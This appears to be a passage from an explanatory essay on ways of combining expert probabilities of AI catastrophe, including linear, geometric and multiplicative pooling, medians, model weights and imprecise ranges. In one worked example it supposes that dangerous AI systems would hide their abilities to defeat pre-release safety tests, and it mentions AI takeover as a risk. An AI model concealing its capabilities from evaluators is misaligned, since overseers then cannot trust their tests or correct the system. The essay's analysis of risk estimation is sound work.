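The answers differ because the concerned camp predicted the result better than the sceptics did. If the result has probability k when no catastrophe is coming, it has probability 5k when one is. The concerned camp should therefore have given the result a probability of 0.2 × 5k + 0.8 × k = 1.8k, and the sceptics 0.0012 × 5k + 0.9988 × k, or about 1.005k. Suppose a planner treats the camps as rival models and starts with 50% confidence in each. After the result, the planner's confidence in the concerned camp should rise to 1.8/(1.8 + 1.005), or about 64%. Averaging the updated opinions with the new weights gives 0.64 × 55.6% + 0.36 × 0.6%, which is again 36%.

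So the 28% comes from keeping the weights equal after evidence has favoured one camp. Elkin and Pettigrew, who credit the general formula to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, think the weights should change. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When they learn that it did, the one who had expected this deserves more weight on today's race. If the weights in a linear pool are model weights (the planner's own probabilities that each camp's model is right), it is not a defect that the pool fails external Bayesianity when the weights are fixed.

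If committee members get equal weights because they have equal standing, a test result gives no reason to change those weights. It is then a defect that the pooled estimate depends on whether the result arrives before or after pooling, because the committee would have no principled way to choose between 28% and 36%. Dietrich and List point out that anyone who controls the evidence could then manipulate the outcome. A company that wanted the lower figure would publish its test result before the committee pooled its opinions.

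The geometric pool avoids this problem. If both camps' odds rise fivefold, the geometric mean of the odds rises by √(5 × 5), which is also five. Multiplicative pooling of the updated opinions counts the result twice, because it assumes that each camp has found separate evidence:

| Rule, with equal weights | Before the evidence | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.1% | 28% | 36% |
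| Geometric | 1.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Multiplicative (simple version) | 0.03% | 0.75% | 0.15% |

The example relies on the two camps agreeing about the strength of the evidence. Dietrich and List assume this agreement in their framework, where people may disagree about prior probabilities but not about what new information implies. The participants in the 2023 study were mostly waiting for different evidence, so they would probably not agree that a given test result was five times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise. A committee that had pooled only its headline probabilities would then have no agreed factor for updating them. It would need each member's probability for every combination of test result and outcome.

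### Safeguards that stop being independent

Two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Linear pooling can produce estimates that treat events as dependent even when every expert considers them independent. Suppose an AI developer relies on two safeguards and both camps think they would fail independently. The concerned camp gives each safeguard a 40% chance of failing, and the sceptics give each 2%. The chance that both fail is then 16% for the concerned camp and 0.04% for the sceptics, which averages to 8.0%. The average chance of failure for each safeguard is 21%, so if the pooled estimates kept the failures independent, the chance that both fail would be 21% of 21%, or 4.4%.

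A planner who averages the camps' probabilities for each safeguard and then multiplies the averages will therefore get about half the risk of one who averages the camps' final estimates. The higher figure is right if one of the camps has the correct model. If one safeguard fails, a planner who began with equal confidence in the two camps should become 95% confident in the concerned camp and put the probability that the other safeguard fails at 38%. The planner should treat the failures as linked because the probability of each depends on which camp is right.

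Kyburg and Pittarelli show that averaging two models' probabilities is safe if one of the models is exactly right, but can lose money if the truth lies between them. In their example, someone knows that a coin lands heads between 10% and 50% of the time. They average the chances of two heads in a row at those extremes, 1% and 25%, and get 13%. An opponent then offers them two bets that are fair by the averaged probabilities. If the true chance of heads is exactly 10% or 50%, they break even in the long run, but if it is 30%, they lose an average of $10 a round.

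Geometric pooling would keep the two safeguards independent and put the chance that both fail at 1.1%, but it doesn't preserve independence for every pair of events. According to Dietrich and List, no rule in the three families preserves all of the experts' shared judgements of independence unless it adopts one person's opinion. They also doubt that a rule should always preserve these judgements, since two events may be independent in someone's probabilities only by numerical accident.

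### Shared and private information

*Bayesian Group Belief* by Dietrich (2008) explains that when experts have found separate evidence, the correct combined probability depends on what they believed before finding it. Suppose two people each put the probability of a hypothesis at 70%. If both started at 50%, the combined probability should be 84%. If both started at 90%, it should be 38%, because each must have found evidence against the hypothesis.

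Suppose two experts start from the same prior odds, o, and each finds private evidence. One expert's evidence multiplies the odds by L₁ and the other's by L₂, so they report odds of o × L₁ and o × L₂. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, someone who had both would hold odds of o × L₁ × L₂, which is the product of the two reported odds divided by o. To combine their estimates this way, the experts need to reveal their prior odds but not their evidence, which may be too complicated to explain.

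This rule is multiplicative pooling with the right correction for the prior. Its distinctive axiom is individualwise Bayesianity, which requires that the result be the same whether one expert learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy it. When the rule is applied to the two camps, the answer depends enormously on the prior:

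| Shared prior | Multiplicative pool of 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

If the prior is 50%, both camps must have found strong evidence against catastrophe. If it is 0.1%, the concerned camp must have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and the sceptics almost no evidence either way. A survey that asks only for current probabilities can't show which of these priors applies.

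Dietrich and List advise using geometric pooling when experts share all their information but interpret it differently, and multiplicative pooling when all their information beyond common background knowledge is private. After weeks of debate, the participants in the 2023 study were close to the shared case, and their remaining disagreement was largely about interpretation. On this advice, their estimates should be pooled geometrically, which gives 1.7%.

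The argument for geometric pooling is less conclusive than the theorem for linear pooling, because other rules also satisfy external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation. Dietrich and List concede that the extra axioms needed to rule those out are technical and not compelling in themselves.

Large surveys fall somewhere in between. Some respondents don't know arguments that others know well, and researchers inside AI companies may have seen results that outsiders haven't. But experts in the same camp read the same papers and trust the same colleagues. Dietrich and List note that neither rule is justified when some information is common to only part of the group. The simple multiplicative pool would be especially misleading here. Applied to all 22 final forecasts in the 2023 study, it would put the chance of catastrophe at about one in 10⁴², because it would treat nearly every estimate below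 50% as separate evidence for safety.

Multiplying experts' probabilities of catastrophe may be unjustified even if they have no evidence in common. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, consider two people who each privately toss the same coin 20 times. Multiplying their full probability distributions for the coin's bias correctly combines their evidence, but multiplying only their probabilities that the next toss will be heads does not.

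Suppose two people each see 20 different tosses of the same coin, each sees 15 heads, and neither had any idea of the coin's bias beforehand. Each should give a 72.7% probability of heads on the next toss. Someone who saw all 40 tosses should give 73.8%, but multiplying the odds gives 87.7%. The linear pool gives 72.7%, and Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a slightly adjusted version gives exactly the right answer. The multiplicative rule fails because both sets of tosses are evidence about the bias, and the outcome of a single toss doesn't settle what the bias is. Probabilities of AI catastrophe seem more like the probability of heads on the next toss than like probabilities about the bias. Experts gather evidence about things such as how hard it is to align an AI system, which affect the chance of catastrophe but don't determine whether it happens. There is therefore an epistemic reason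 to use a nearly linear pool in at least one kind of case.

### Upco

A second defence of multiplicative pooling doesn't require experts to know each other's evidence. Philosophers also call the simple version of the rule "upco", from "updating on the credences (degrees of belief) of others". *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) starts with someone who is 40% confident that a candidate will win an election and then reads an equally well-informed columnist who says 80%. Averaging the two gives 60%. Upco multiplies odds of 2/3 by odds of 4 and gives 73%.

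The reader's other opinions should then change too, such as the probability that the candidate's party will win a majority. The standard method is Jeffrey conditionalisation, in which the reader leaves unchanged the probability of a majority if the candidate wins and the probability if the candidate loses, then recalculates the overall figure using the new 73%. If the reader then finds a column about another candidate, they repeat the procedure. The order of the columns shouldn't affect the result, but with linear or geometric pooling it generally does.

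Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant and also meets four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if one person is at 50%, the result rises with the other person's probability.
- Uniformity preservation: two people at 50% stay at 50%.
- Continuity: small changes in opinion don't make the result jump.
- Symmetry: swapping the two people's probabilities makes no difference.

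They don't present upco as the best rule for every purpose. Symmetry, for instance, is wrong if one person knows more than the other.

Upco is a poor fit for AI risk because it treats 50% as the neutral point. A minister who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and then hears an equally well-informed expert say 20% would have to drop to 2.7%, even though the expert is more worried. That makes sense only if both started near 50% and found separate reasons for reassurance. If both had instead started at 1%, the corrected rule would take the minister to 73%. The choice of neutral point matters far more here than the order of consultation, which is also irrelevant under the corrected rule because each expert contributes a fixed multiplier. But the corrected rule violates uniformity preservation, so it isn't the rule that the theorem singles out.

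### The median

Survey organisers often report the median instead of using any of the three formulas. This has advantages for a single yes-or-no question. The sceptic who twice raised a tiny forecast tenfold would not have moved the median. With an odd number of experts, the median also satisfies external Bayesianity for evidence whose strength everyone agrees on, because updating on that evidence doesn't change the order of their forecasts.

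Problems arise when the panel answers several connected questions. Suppose three experts give these probabilities:

| | Takeover | Misuse | No catastrophe | Either catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 1% | 79% | 21% |
| Expert B | 1% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| Expert C | 1% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 79% | 21% |

The median probabilities of takeover, misuse and no catastrophe add up to 81%. Takeover and misuse each have a median of 1%, but the median probability of either catastrophe happening is 21%. Aczél and Wagner, and also McConway, proved that a method that depends only on the experts' answers to the question at hand and respects unanimity must be a linear pool to guarantee consistent probabilities. The median meets both conditions but isn't a linear pool, so it can't always produce consistent probabilities. Rescaling the three medians to add up to 100% would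 hide the inconsistency and put the risk of catastrophe at 2.5%, although two of the three experts put it at 21%.

A split panel also makes the median unstable. If eleven people say 20% and eleven say 0.12%, the median, taken as the midpoint of the two middle answers, is 10.06%. Adding one more person who says 20% raises it to 20%, while adding one who says 0.12% lowers it to 0.12%. The arithmetic mean would move only to 10.5% or 9.6%. In real panels, the median is more stable when many people give intermediate answers, as respondents to the AI Impacts survey did. A median of 5% is stable if a large share of respondents gave answers close to 5%, so organisers should publish the full distribution alongside it to let readers check.

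### Expert opinions as evidence

Instead of using an averaging formula, a planner could also treat the experts' estimates as evidence, an approach called supra-Bayesian pooling. The planner starts with a prior probability of catastrophe and judges how likely the experts would be to give these particular estimates if a catastrophe were coming, and how likely if it weren't. The planner then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior.

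Suppose a planner starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe, then learns that experts are split between 20% and 0.12%. If the planner thinks this split is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, the disagreement is uninformative and the probability stays at 5%. If the planner thinks the split is twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming, the probability rises to 9.5%. Someone might argue for the second view because few well-informed people would seriously worry about a safe technology, though a critic might reply that new technologies always attract alarm.

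The approach also reveals a problem with averaging as a plan for deferring to experts. A minister might plan to adopt either expert's figure after hearing only that expert, and the average after hearing both. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) explain that this plan is incoherent unless the minister is certain the two will agree. Suppose the highest figure either expert might give is 20%, and the minister hears it from one of them and adopts it. The minister's final probabilities, averaged over everything the other expert might say, must then come to 20%. But the average of the two experts' figures falls below 20% whenever the other expert gives a lower figure, and it can never exceed 20%. Geometric pooling has the same problem on yes-or-no questions.

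Supra-Bayesian pooling works well where the planner knows how the sources behave. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods for combining data from sensors, for example to track a moving target. Engineers can model how a sensor's readings depend on the target's position and how different sensors' errors are related.

Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI experts, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. Dietrich adds that a group that had to agree on the prior and on the likelihood of every possible set of opinions might face a harder pooling problem than the one it started with. That objection is weaker for one planner forming a personal view. The planner's numbers will be rough, but the planner has to state explicitly how much can be learned from the experts' disagreement.

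### What the axioms leave open

The theorem on linear pooling and the result on external Bayesianity together imply that a rule with fixed weights can satisfy eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity only if it ignores all but one expert. Elkin and Pettigrew find that keeping the experts' probabilities as a set satisfies every axiom they consider. Anyone who wants a single number instead has to choose which axiom to give up.

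The axioms also don't determine the weights. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, warn that a geometric pool depends heavily on its weights. For the two camps, raising the concerned camp's weight from 40% to 60% increases the linear pool by about half, from 8.1% to 12.0%, and nearly triples the geometric pool, from 1.0% to 2.9%. A committee that can't agree on the weights may therefore disagree proportionally more about the result if it uses the geometric pool.

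The axioms also don't determine how much small probabilities matter. Neyman and Roughgarden link this question to scoring rules, which are formulas for rewarding accurate forecasters. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. A quadratic rule, which penalises the squared distance from the truth, treats them almost equally. A logarithmic rule penalises the second forecaster much more. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that someone who is paid by a scoring rule, and who pays the experts by the same rule, gets the best guaranteed profit by using the linear pool if the rule is quadratic and the geometric pool if it is logarithmic.

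The choice between 10.1% and 1.7% therefore depends partly on which errors matter to the planner. If the planner multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake, a fall from 1% to 0.1% changes the result far less than a fall from 20% to 10%, which favours the linear pool. If the planner has to judge whether a risk is below some very low limit, tenfold differences near zero matter most, which favours the geometric pool.

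## What is lost when estimates built on different models are averaged?

Linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling all give a planner a single number, and some policy analysts think nobody should produce one when experts disagree deeply. *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith 1996) responded to a forecast of sea-level rise that combined the opinions of climate experts. It advised analysts who have difficulty combining opinions to take this as a warning that they are doing the wrong kind of analysis, rather than as a reason to look for a better formula.

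Keith criticized end-to-end analysis, which for climate runs from emissions to the costs and benefits of each policy and needs an agreed input at every stage. It would suit a "benevolent world dictator" choosing one policy for everybody, which Keith thought unrealistic. He argued that less ambitious analyses give more robust results because they rely less on combined opinions. In AI policy, for example, a legislator deciding whether companies must report serious accidents may not need a probability of extinction.

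Planners can't always narrow the question like this. A treasury that divides a fixed budget between pandemic defences and AI safety has to compare the two risks, and engineers have to choose a height for a sea wall. Twenty years after Keith's paper, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments …”*, were still discussing how best to combine experts' judgements about melting ice sheets.

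In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan draws on many interview studies of climate and energy experts and thinks it generally better to display the range of their judgements than to combine them. Morgan picks experts to cover all the major perspectives in a field, so the number of panel members who hold a view is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right. And if experts use very different models, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. For example, the two camps' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future are 2045 and 2450. The midpoint is about 2248, so a government that prepared for that date would be about two centuries off under either camp's model.

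But that absurd date comes from averaging best guesses. A linear pool averages probabilities, so it would keep one peak around 2045 and another around 2450. The same distinction matters for Morgan's warning that analysts should never feed combined distributions into a non-linear model. If flood damage rises with the square of sea-level rise, and one expert is certain of 0.2 metres while another is certain of 1 metre, averaging the two levels gives 0.6 metres and damage of 0.36 units. Averaging the two damage figures gives 0.52, and so does a linear pool that gives each level a 50% chance. Morgan's rule is therefore too strict for a linear pool of a single input, but it is right for a model with several inputs if the analyst pools each one separately, as happened with the two safeguards that both camps expected to fail independently.

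Bolger and Rowe had written that policymaking commonly needs a single representation of an uncertain quantity. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, replied that policymakers commonly want one because it simplifies their lives, but that they should face important disagreements instead of using a mathematical procedure to hide them. That is good advice for an adviser reporting to a minister, but it is less help to the minister, who still has to decide what to do after seeing the range of estimates.

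### Giving each model a weight

The best defence of pooling starts with the minister's own opinion about which camp is right. If the minister gives the concerned camp's model a weight of w and the sceptics' model 1 − w, the law of total probability determines the overall chance of catastrophe:

P(catastrophe) = w × P(catastrophe if the concerned model is right) + (1 − w) × P(catastrophe if the sceptical model is right)

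If the two conditional probabilities are 20% and 0.12%, equal weights give a total of 10.06%, and a weight of 10% on the concerned model gives 2.1%. This calculation is a linear pool, but it doesn't depend on any axiom about how to treat experts fairly. Anyone who accepts the weights and the conditional probabilities but believes a different total is inconsistent.

Romeijn's *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* supports this view by representing linear pooling as a Bayesian update on other people's opinions. Under certain assumptions, each person's weight corresponds to how reliably they arrive at the truth. Condorcet's jury theorem uses the same quantity. It says that a majority is more likely to be right than one voter if the voters judge independently and each is right more often than not. *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway, 1990)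 reviews several other meanings that weights can have, so a minister who borrows someone else's weights should ask what they stand for. For instance, the even split in the 2023 study came from recruitment and is no reason to give the concerned model a weight of 50%.

The formula also needs the probability of catastrophe if a camp's model is right, which may not be the figure the camp reports. A careful expert who reports 20% has already allowed for the possibility that the other side is right. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe is one in three if advanced AI turns out to be an uncontrollable agent, and zero if it remains a tool. The concerned camp reports 20% because it puts the chance of an uncontrollable agent at 60%, and the sceptics report 0.12% because they put it at 0.36%. A minister who puts it at 50% should then believe that the chance of catastrophe is 16.7%.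 Averaging the two reported figures gives 10.06%, which is too low because the concerned camp had already reduced its figure to reflect its own doubts about the agent model, and averaging reduces it again for the minister's doubts.

Interviewers can avoid this mistake by asking experts about the models directly. Morgan describes work by John Evans and colleagues on whether low doses of formaldehyde cause cancer. Health experts used probability trees to judge the relative likelihood of several biological models. A similar study of AI would ask each expert how likely each picture of AI is to be correct, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were.

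Both camps' models could also be wrong. *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* (Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, 2016) explains how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, handled this possibility. For a scenario with continually rising emissions, 90% of the distribution fitted to climate models' results lay between 2.6°C and 4.8°C of warming by 2100. Because the models share biases, the IPCC gave that range a probability of only "at least 66%", which leaves up to 34% for outcomes outside it, rather than 10%. If the minister reserves 20% for the possibility that neither camp is right and splits the rest equally between them, the two camps' models contribute 8.0% to the estimate. The total could then be anything from 8.0% to 28%, depending on how dangerous the unknown alternative is.

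Morgan has a more basic doubt about whether anyone has predictive expertise on questions where individual and social behaviour determine the outcome. The risk of AI catastrophe depends partly on such behaviour, and forecasters disagree about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act. If nobody has expertise here, keeping the camps' estimates apart won't make them more informative.

### When one number is enough

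An average with well-chosen weights loses nothing in a single choice whose payoffs depend only on whether the catastrophe happens. Suppose an emergency food reserve costs 1 unit and saves 20 units if the catastrophe happens. Its expected net benefit is 20 × 20% − 1 = 3 on the concerned model and 20 × 0.12% − 1 = −0.976 on the sceptical model. These average to 1.012, which is also what the minister would get by using the average probability, 10.06%.

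Dutch regulators had a fairly similar problem when they needed to know how far housing should be from sites that handle toxic chemicals. Thompson and colleagues describe a study in which 27 toxicologists, about five per chemical, estimated the doses that kill people. The organisers pooled the answers into one curve for each chemical, giving more weight to experts who did better on test questions with known answers. The regulators needed a single distance for each chemical, and they could use the pooled curve to find the one that met the safety standard.

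When a policy's effect depends on why a catastrophe would happen, planners need more than an overall probability to judge it. Suppose the sceptics think mandatory safety tests before release would remove 90% of the risk, while the concerned camp thinks they would remove only 5% because dangerous systems would hide their abilities. A planner who averages the camps' risk estimates (0.12% and 20%) and then separately averages their estimates of the reduction gets a risk of 10.06% and a reduction of 47.5%, and so expects tests to cut the chance of catastrophe by 4.8 percentage points. But the cut is 0.11 points under the sceptical model (90% of 0.12%) and one point under the concerned model (5% of 20%). With equal weights, the expected cut is 0.55 points, less than an eighth of the planner's figure.

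A planner can still weight the models, because working out the policy's effect under each one and then averaging the results gives 0.55. The mistake is to average the probabilities first and discard the models that explain them.

Averaging too early can also hide the value of waiting. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard that costs 5 would certainly prevent it. At a probability of 10.06%, buying the safeguard is better than accepting an expected loss of 10.06. But suppose a study could establish which camp's model is right before the minister has to commit. The minister would then buy the safeguard if the concerned camp is right, and accept an expected loss of 0.12 if the sceptics are. The expected cost of this plan is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 2.56, about half the cost of acting now.

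If everyone had instead agreed on 10.06% for the same reasons, the average would be the same, but there would be no rival models for the study to distinguish and so no such reason to wait. Even when the camps disagree, the minister should buy the safeguard immediately if waiting adds more than 2.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Any real study would also probably be less decisive, since participants in the 2023 study expected even their best questions to narrow the gap only a little.

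### Agreement for opposite reasons

Averaging can also reject a policy that everyone supports. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, more Westernised neighbour. One group hopes that an influx of goods, people and techniques will end the old way of life. The other values it and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons.

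The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose two people are considering whether their country should merge its advanced AI companies into one national project. The first expects AI to remain a tool and thinks the merger would then bring prosperity, but would dread giving an uncontrollable agent the resources of a state. The second expects uncontrollable agents and thinks one project would be easier to shut down than many, but would dread a government with a monopoly on controllable AI. Compared with the status quo, they value the merger like this:

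| | Chance AI remains a tool | Value if tool | Value if agent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% | +1 | −2 | +0.4 |
| Second person | 20% | −2 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average of the two | 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both people want the merger, but a planner who averages their beliefs and their values rejects it.

Changing the weights doesn't generally remove the problem. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that it affects any two Bayesians (people who maximise expected value using a single set of probabilities) who differ in both their probabilities and their values. A compromise between them can't both respect every preference they share and be consistently Bayesian unless it adopts one person's view entirely.

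A small change to the example shows why. If the possible loss is 4 instead of 2, each person expects exactly zero. Let w be the first person's weight in the averaged beliefs and v their weight in the averaged values. The planner's expected value is then:

−3 × [w(1 − v) + v(1 − w)]

This is negative unless one person's beliefs and values get all the weight. If the loss is just under 4, both people slightly favor the policy, but the planner still rejects it. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, by the same three researchers, found that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive even if the value of a prize can depend on what happens, as money might be worth less after a disaster.

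Mongin blames the unanimity principle, which economists call the Pareto principle, rather than the averaging. The merger example supports this. If the two people agreed on the chance that AI remains a tool, the first would support the merger only if that chance were above two-thirds, and the second only if it were below one-third. So both can support it only while they disagree about that chance, which makes their shared support poor evidence that the merger is a good idea.

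This doesn't prove that the planner's −0.5 is correct. That figure depends on measuring two people's values on one scale, and Mongin argues that spurious unanimity doesn't commit an observer to the opposite preference. Mongin also separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that citizens' unanimous decisions should be carried out. A parliament could legitimately pass the merger as a bargain, but its advisers shouldn't cite the unanimous support as a reason to expect good results.

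The problem may be less serious for AI than the theorem suggests, because the theorem applies only when people differ in both values and beliefs. *Why They Disagree* found that optimists and pessimists differ mainly over causes and forecasts. When people share the same values, a linear pool never leads to rejecting a policy they all favour, because the pooled expected value is a weighted average of their own. A geometric pool can lead to rejecting such a policy. It gave a risk of 3.1% for two experts who both said 5% but feared different kinds of catastrophe. Using that figure would mean rejecting a policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4%, although both experts would support it.

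Even unanimous probabilities can mislead, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%, and someone who drew a white one will answer 10%. If both say 10%, the linear and geometric pools are also 10%. But the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

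Once the two people hear each other's answers, they can work this out too, and both will change their answers to 100%. So pooling is riskier after an anonymous survey than after a long debate like the one in the 2023 study, where people had a chance to learn from each other's opinions.

### Keeping the range

Mongin's solution is to restrict or give up the unanimity principle. Another solution is to stop requiring a group to have a single probability. Seidenfeld (2012) introduces imprecise probabilities for this purpose in *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two people give probabilities of 20% and 40%, and their collective opinion is the whole interval from 20% to 40%. For the two AI camps, the interval would run from 0.12% to 20%.

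Elkin (2021) argues against linear pooling by treating a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it happens, and should sell that bet for 10 cents or more. A committee that adopts the average of 10.06% would buy such a bet on catastrophe for 10 cents, although the sceptics think it is worth only 0.12 cents. It would also sell the bet for 11 cents, although the concerned camp thinks it is worth 20. Elkin requires that a group not trade at prices its members regret before the outcome is known. A committee that keeps the range can meet this requirement by buying only below 0.12 cents and selling only above 20.

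But that committee will hardly ever trade. It will have the same trouble with policies, since the food reserve is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, and the committee's range includes values above and below that. One remedy is to judge each option by its worst expected result across the range. For a simple safeguard like the reserve, this means acting as if the chance were 20%, so the most worried member decides. If Yampolskiy joined with an estimate of 99%, the committee would have to act on it, however many other members it had. A weighted average at least limits how much one person can change the result.

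A range also makes it harder to learn which camp is right. Both camps considered the test result from the previous section five times more likely if a catastrophe is coming. Three independent results of that strength would move the range to between 13% and 97%. Both ends are updated correctly, but the range doesn't reflect that the concerned camp predicted the results better. A planner who started with equal confidence in the two models would, after the three results, be 96% confident in the concerned camp's model and put the chance of catastrophe at 93%. A committee that keeps the range could add a rule for dropping a model after enough bad predictions, but that would be a crude way of weighting the models.

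### Does every action imply a weight?

Defenders of pooling can also object that it is unavoidable, because anyone who acts reveals a weight, even if they don't admit to having one. In the food reserve example, the reserve is worth buying if the minister's weight on the concerned model is above about 25%, where the overall probability reaches 5%. A minister who buys it therefore acts like someone whose weight is at least about 25%. But the purchase doesn't show whether the weight is 30% or 90%, or whether the minister has a precise weight at all.

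An observer may not be able to infer even that much from the purchase, because the minister's values also affect the decision. If the minister values what the reserve would save at 40 units instead of 20, the break-even weight falls to 12%. The purchase could therefore come from a minister who is more worried or from one who places a higher value on what the reserve would save. If a policy is best under both models, choosing it is consistent with any weight from zero to 100%.

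The objection is stronger when someone makes several related choices. Suppose a second reserve also costs 1 unit but would save 50, which makes it worth buying at any weight above 9%. No weight can justify a minister buying the first reserve and refusing the second, because the minister would pay the same amount for less protection. Thinking in terms of weights helps catch such mistakes, even for a planner who doesn't want to commit to a precise figure.

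A planner can therefore often work with a break-even weight instead of an exact one. A minister who can't say whether the concerned model is 40% or 60% likely to be right can still buy the first reserve, because both figures are well above its break-even weight of 25%. If another policy is worthwhile only above 50%, the minister will have to think harder about who is right or look for a policy that depends less on the answer.

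## When does averaging make forecasts more accurate?

Averages of many people's forecasts are usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few years, and often within weeks. The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, asked 172 questions, of which 38 now have known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. The median was perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

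Pooling rival models worked well for forecasting COVID-19 deaths. Research groups with quite different models of the epidemic sent weekly forecasts of deaths to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them into one forecast, called an ensemble. Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared the ensemble with 27 individual models from April 2020 to October 2021 and found the ensemble the most consistently accurate. A third of the models failed to beat a naive baseline. Forecast errors were three to five times larger at 20 weeks ahead than at one week.

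A prediction market price also pools opinions, because traders who disagree move it up and down. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and found that events happened about as often as their prices implied. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that there were systematic biases in some highly consequential areas, so prices that are reliable overall may be unreliable on a particular subject.

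### How errors cancel

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For any group of forecasts:

score of the average = average of the members' scores − variance of the forecasts

The variance is never negative, so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the members do on average. In the 2023 study, the concerned AI camp forecast 20% and the sceptics forecast 0.12%. If no catastrophe happens, those forecasts score 0.040 and almost zero, so a planner who picked a camp by tossing a coin would expect a score of 0.020. The arithmetic mean of 10.06% scores 0.010, which is better than the coin toss but far worse than the sceptics. If a catastrophe does happen, the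 mean scores 0.81, which is worse than the concerned camp's 0.64.

On a single yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, the average can never be more accurate than the better camp's forecast, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and never lies between the two forecasts. Averaging beats both camps only over many questions, when each camp is closer on some of them, as is usual in a forecasting tournament.

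How much averaging helps also depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, the error of an average of n forecasters has variance:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging eleven forecasts cuts the error variance from σ² to σ²/11, or about 0.09σ². If ρ is 0.5, as it might be within one camp, averaging eleven forecasts cuts it only to 0.55σ², and averaging a million cuts it only to 0.50σ². If eleven people then join from a second camp, whose errors are just as large and just as correlated with each other but uncorrelated with the first camp's, the average of all 22 forecasts has an error variance of 0.27σ². In this example, adding eleven people from the other camp therefore reduces the variance more than adding any number from the same camp.

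The argument for pooling forecasts across camps is strong, but it depends on the camps' errors being unrelated. A post that the journalist Kelsey Piper co-drafted found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised both machine learning researchers and superforecasters. An average of the two groups' forecasts would also have been too low.

Even a group with a shared bias can become more accurate by exchanging estimates. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) ran two web experiments in which American partisans answered factual questions known to elicit political bias, saw estimates from peers in their own party, and answered again. Their answers became more accurate, and the gap between the parties narrowed. The questions were about quantities with known values, so partisans' errors came from ignorance as well as bias, and their peers' estimates could correct the ignorance. Eight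 weeks of debate narrowed the gap between the AI camps much less, because their members had already read a good deal and disagreed about what it implied.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran geopolitical forecasting tournaments with thousands of participants. Researchers analysing the results found that they could often improve an average forecast by extremising it, which means moving it further from 50%. The usual method is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 2, for example, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so a forecast of 80% becomes 94%.

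Satopää and colleagues (2014) took the geometric mean of forecasters' odds and raised it to a power estimated from the data. On 69 geopolitical questions with more than 1,300 forecasters, this beat several widely used ways of averaging. Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons why averages tend to be too close to 50%. When a forecast is near 0% or 100%, random error mostly pushes it towards the middle. Each forecaster also sensibly hedges for what they don't know, even if someone else in the group knows it.

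To illustrate the second reason, suppose two weather forecasters both start at 50% for rain. Each has one instrument that is right 80% of the time, and the instruments err independently. When both instruments indicate rain, each forecaster says 80%, so their average is also 80%. But it rains on 94% of such days, because agreement between two independent instruments is stronger evidence than one reading. The average is therefore not calibrated, even though each forecaster is, meaning that it rains on 80% of the days to which that forecaster gives 80%.

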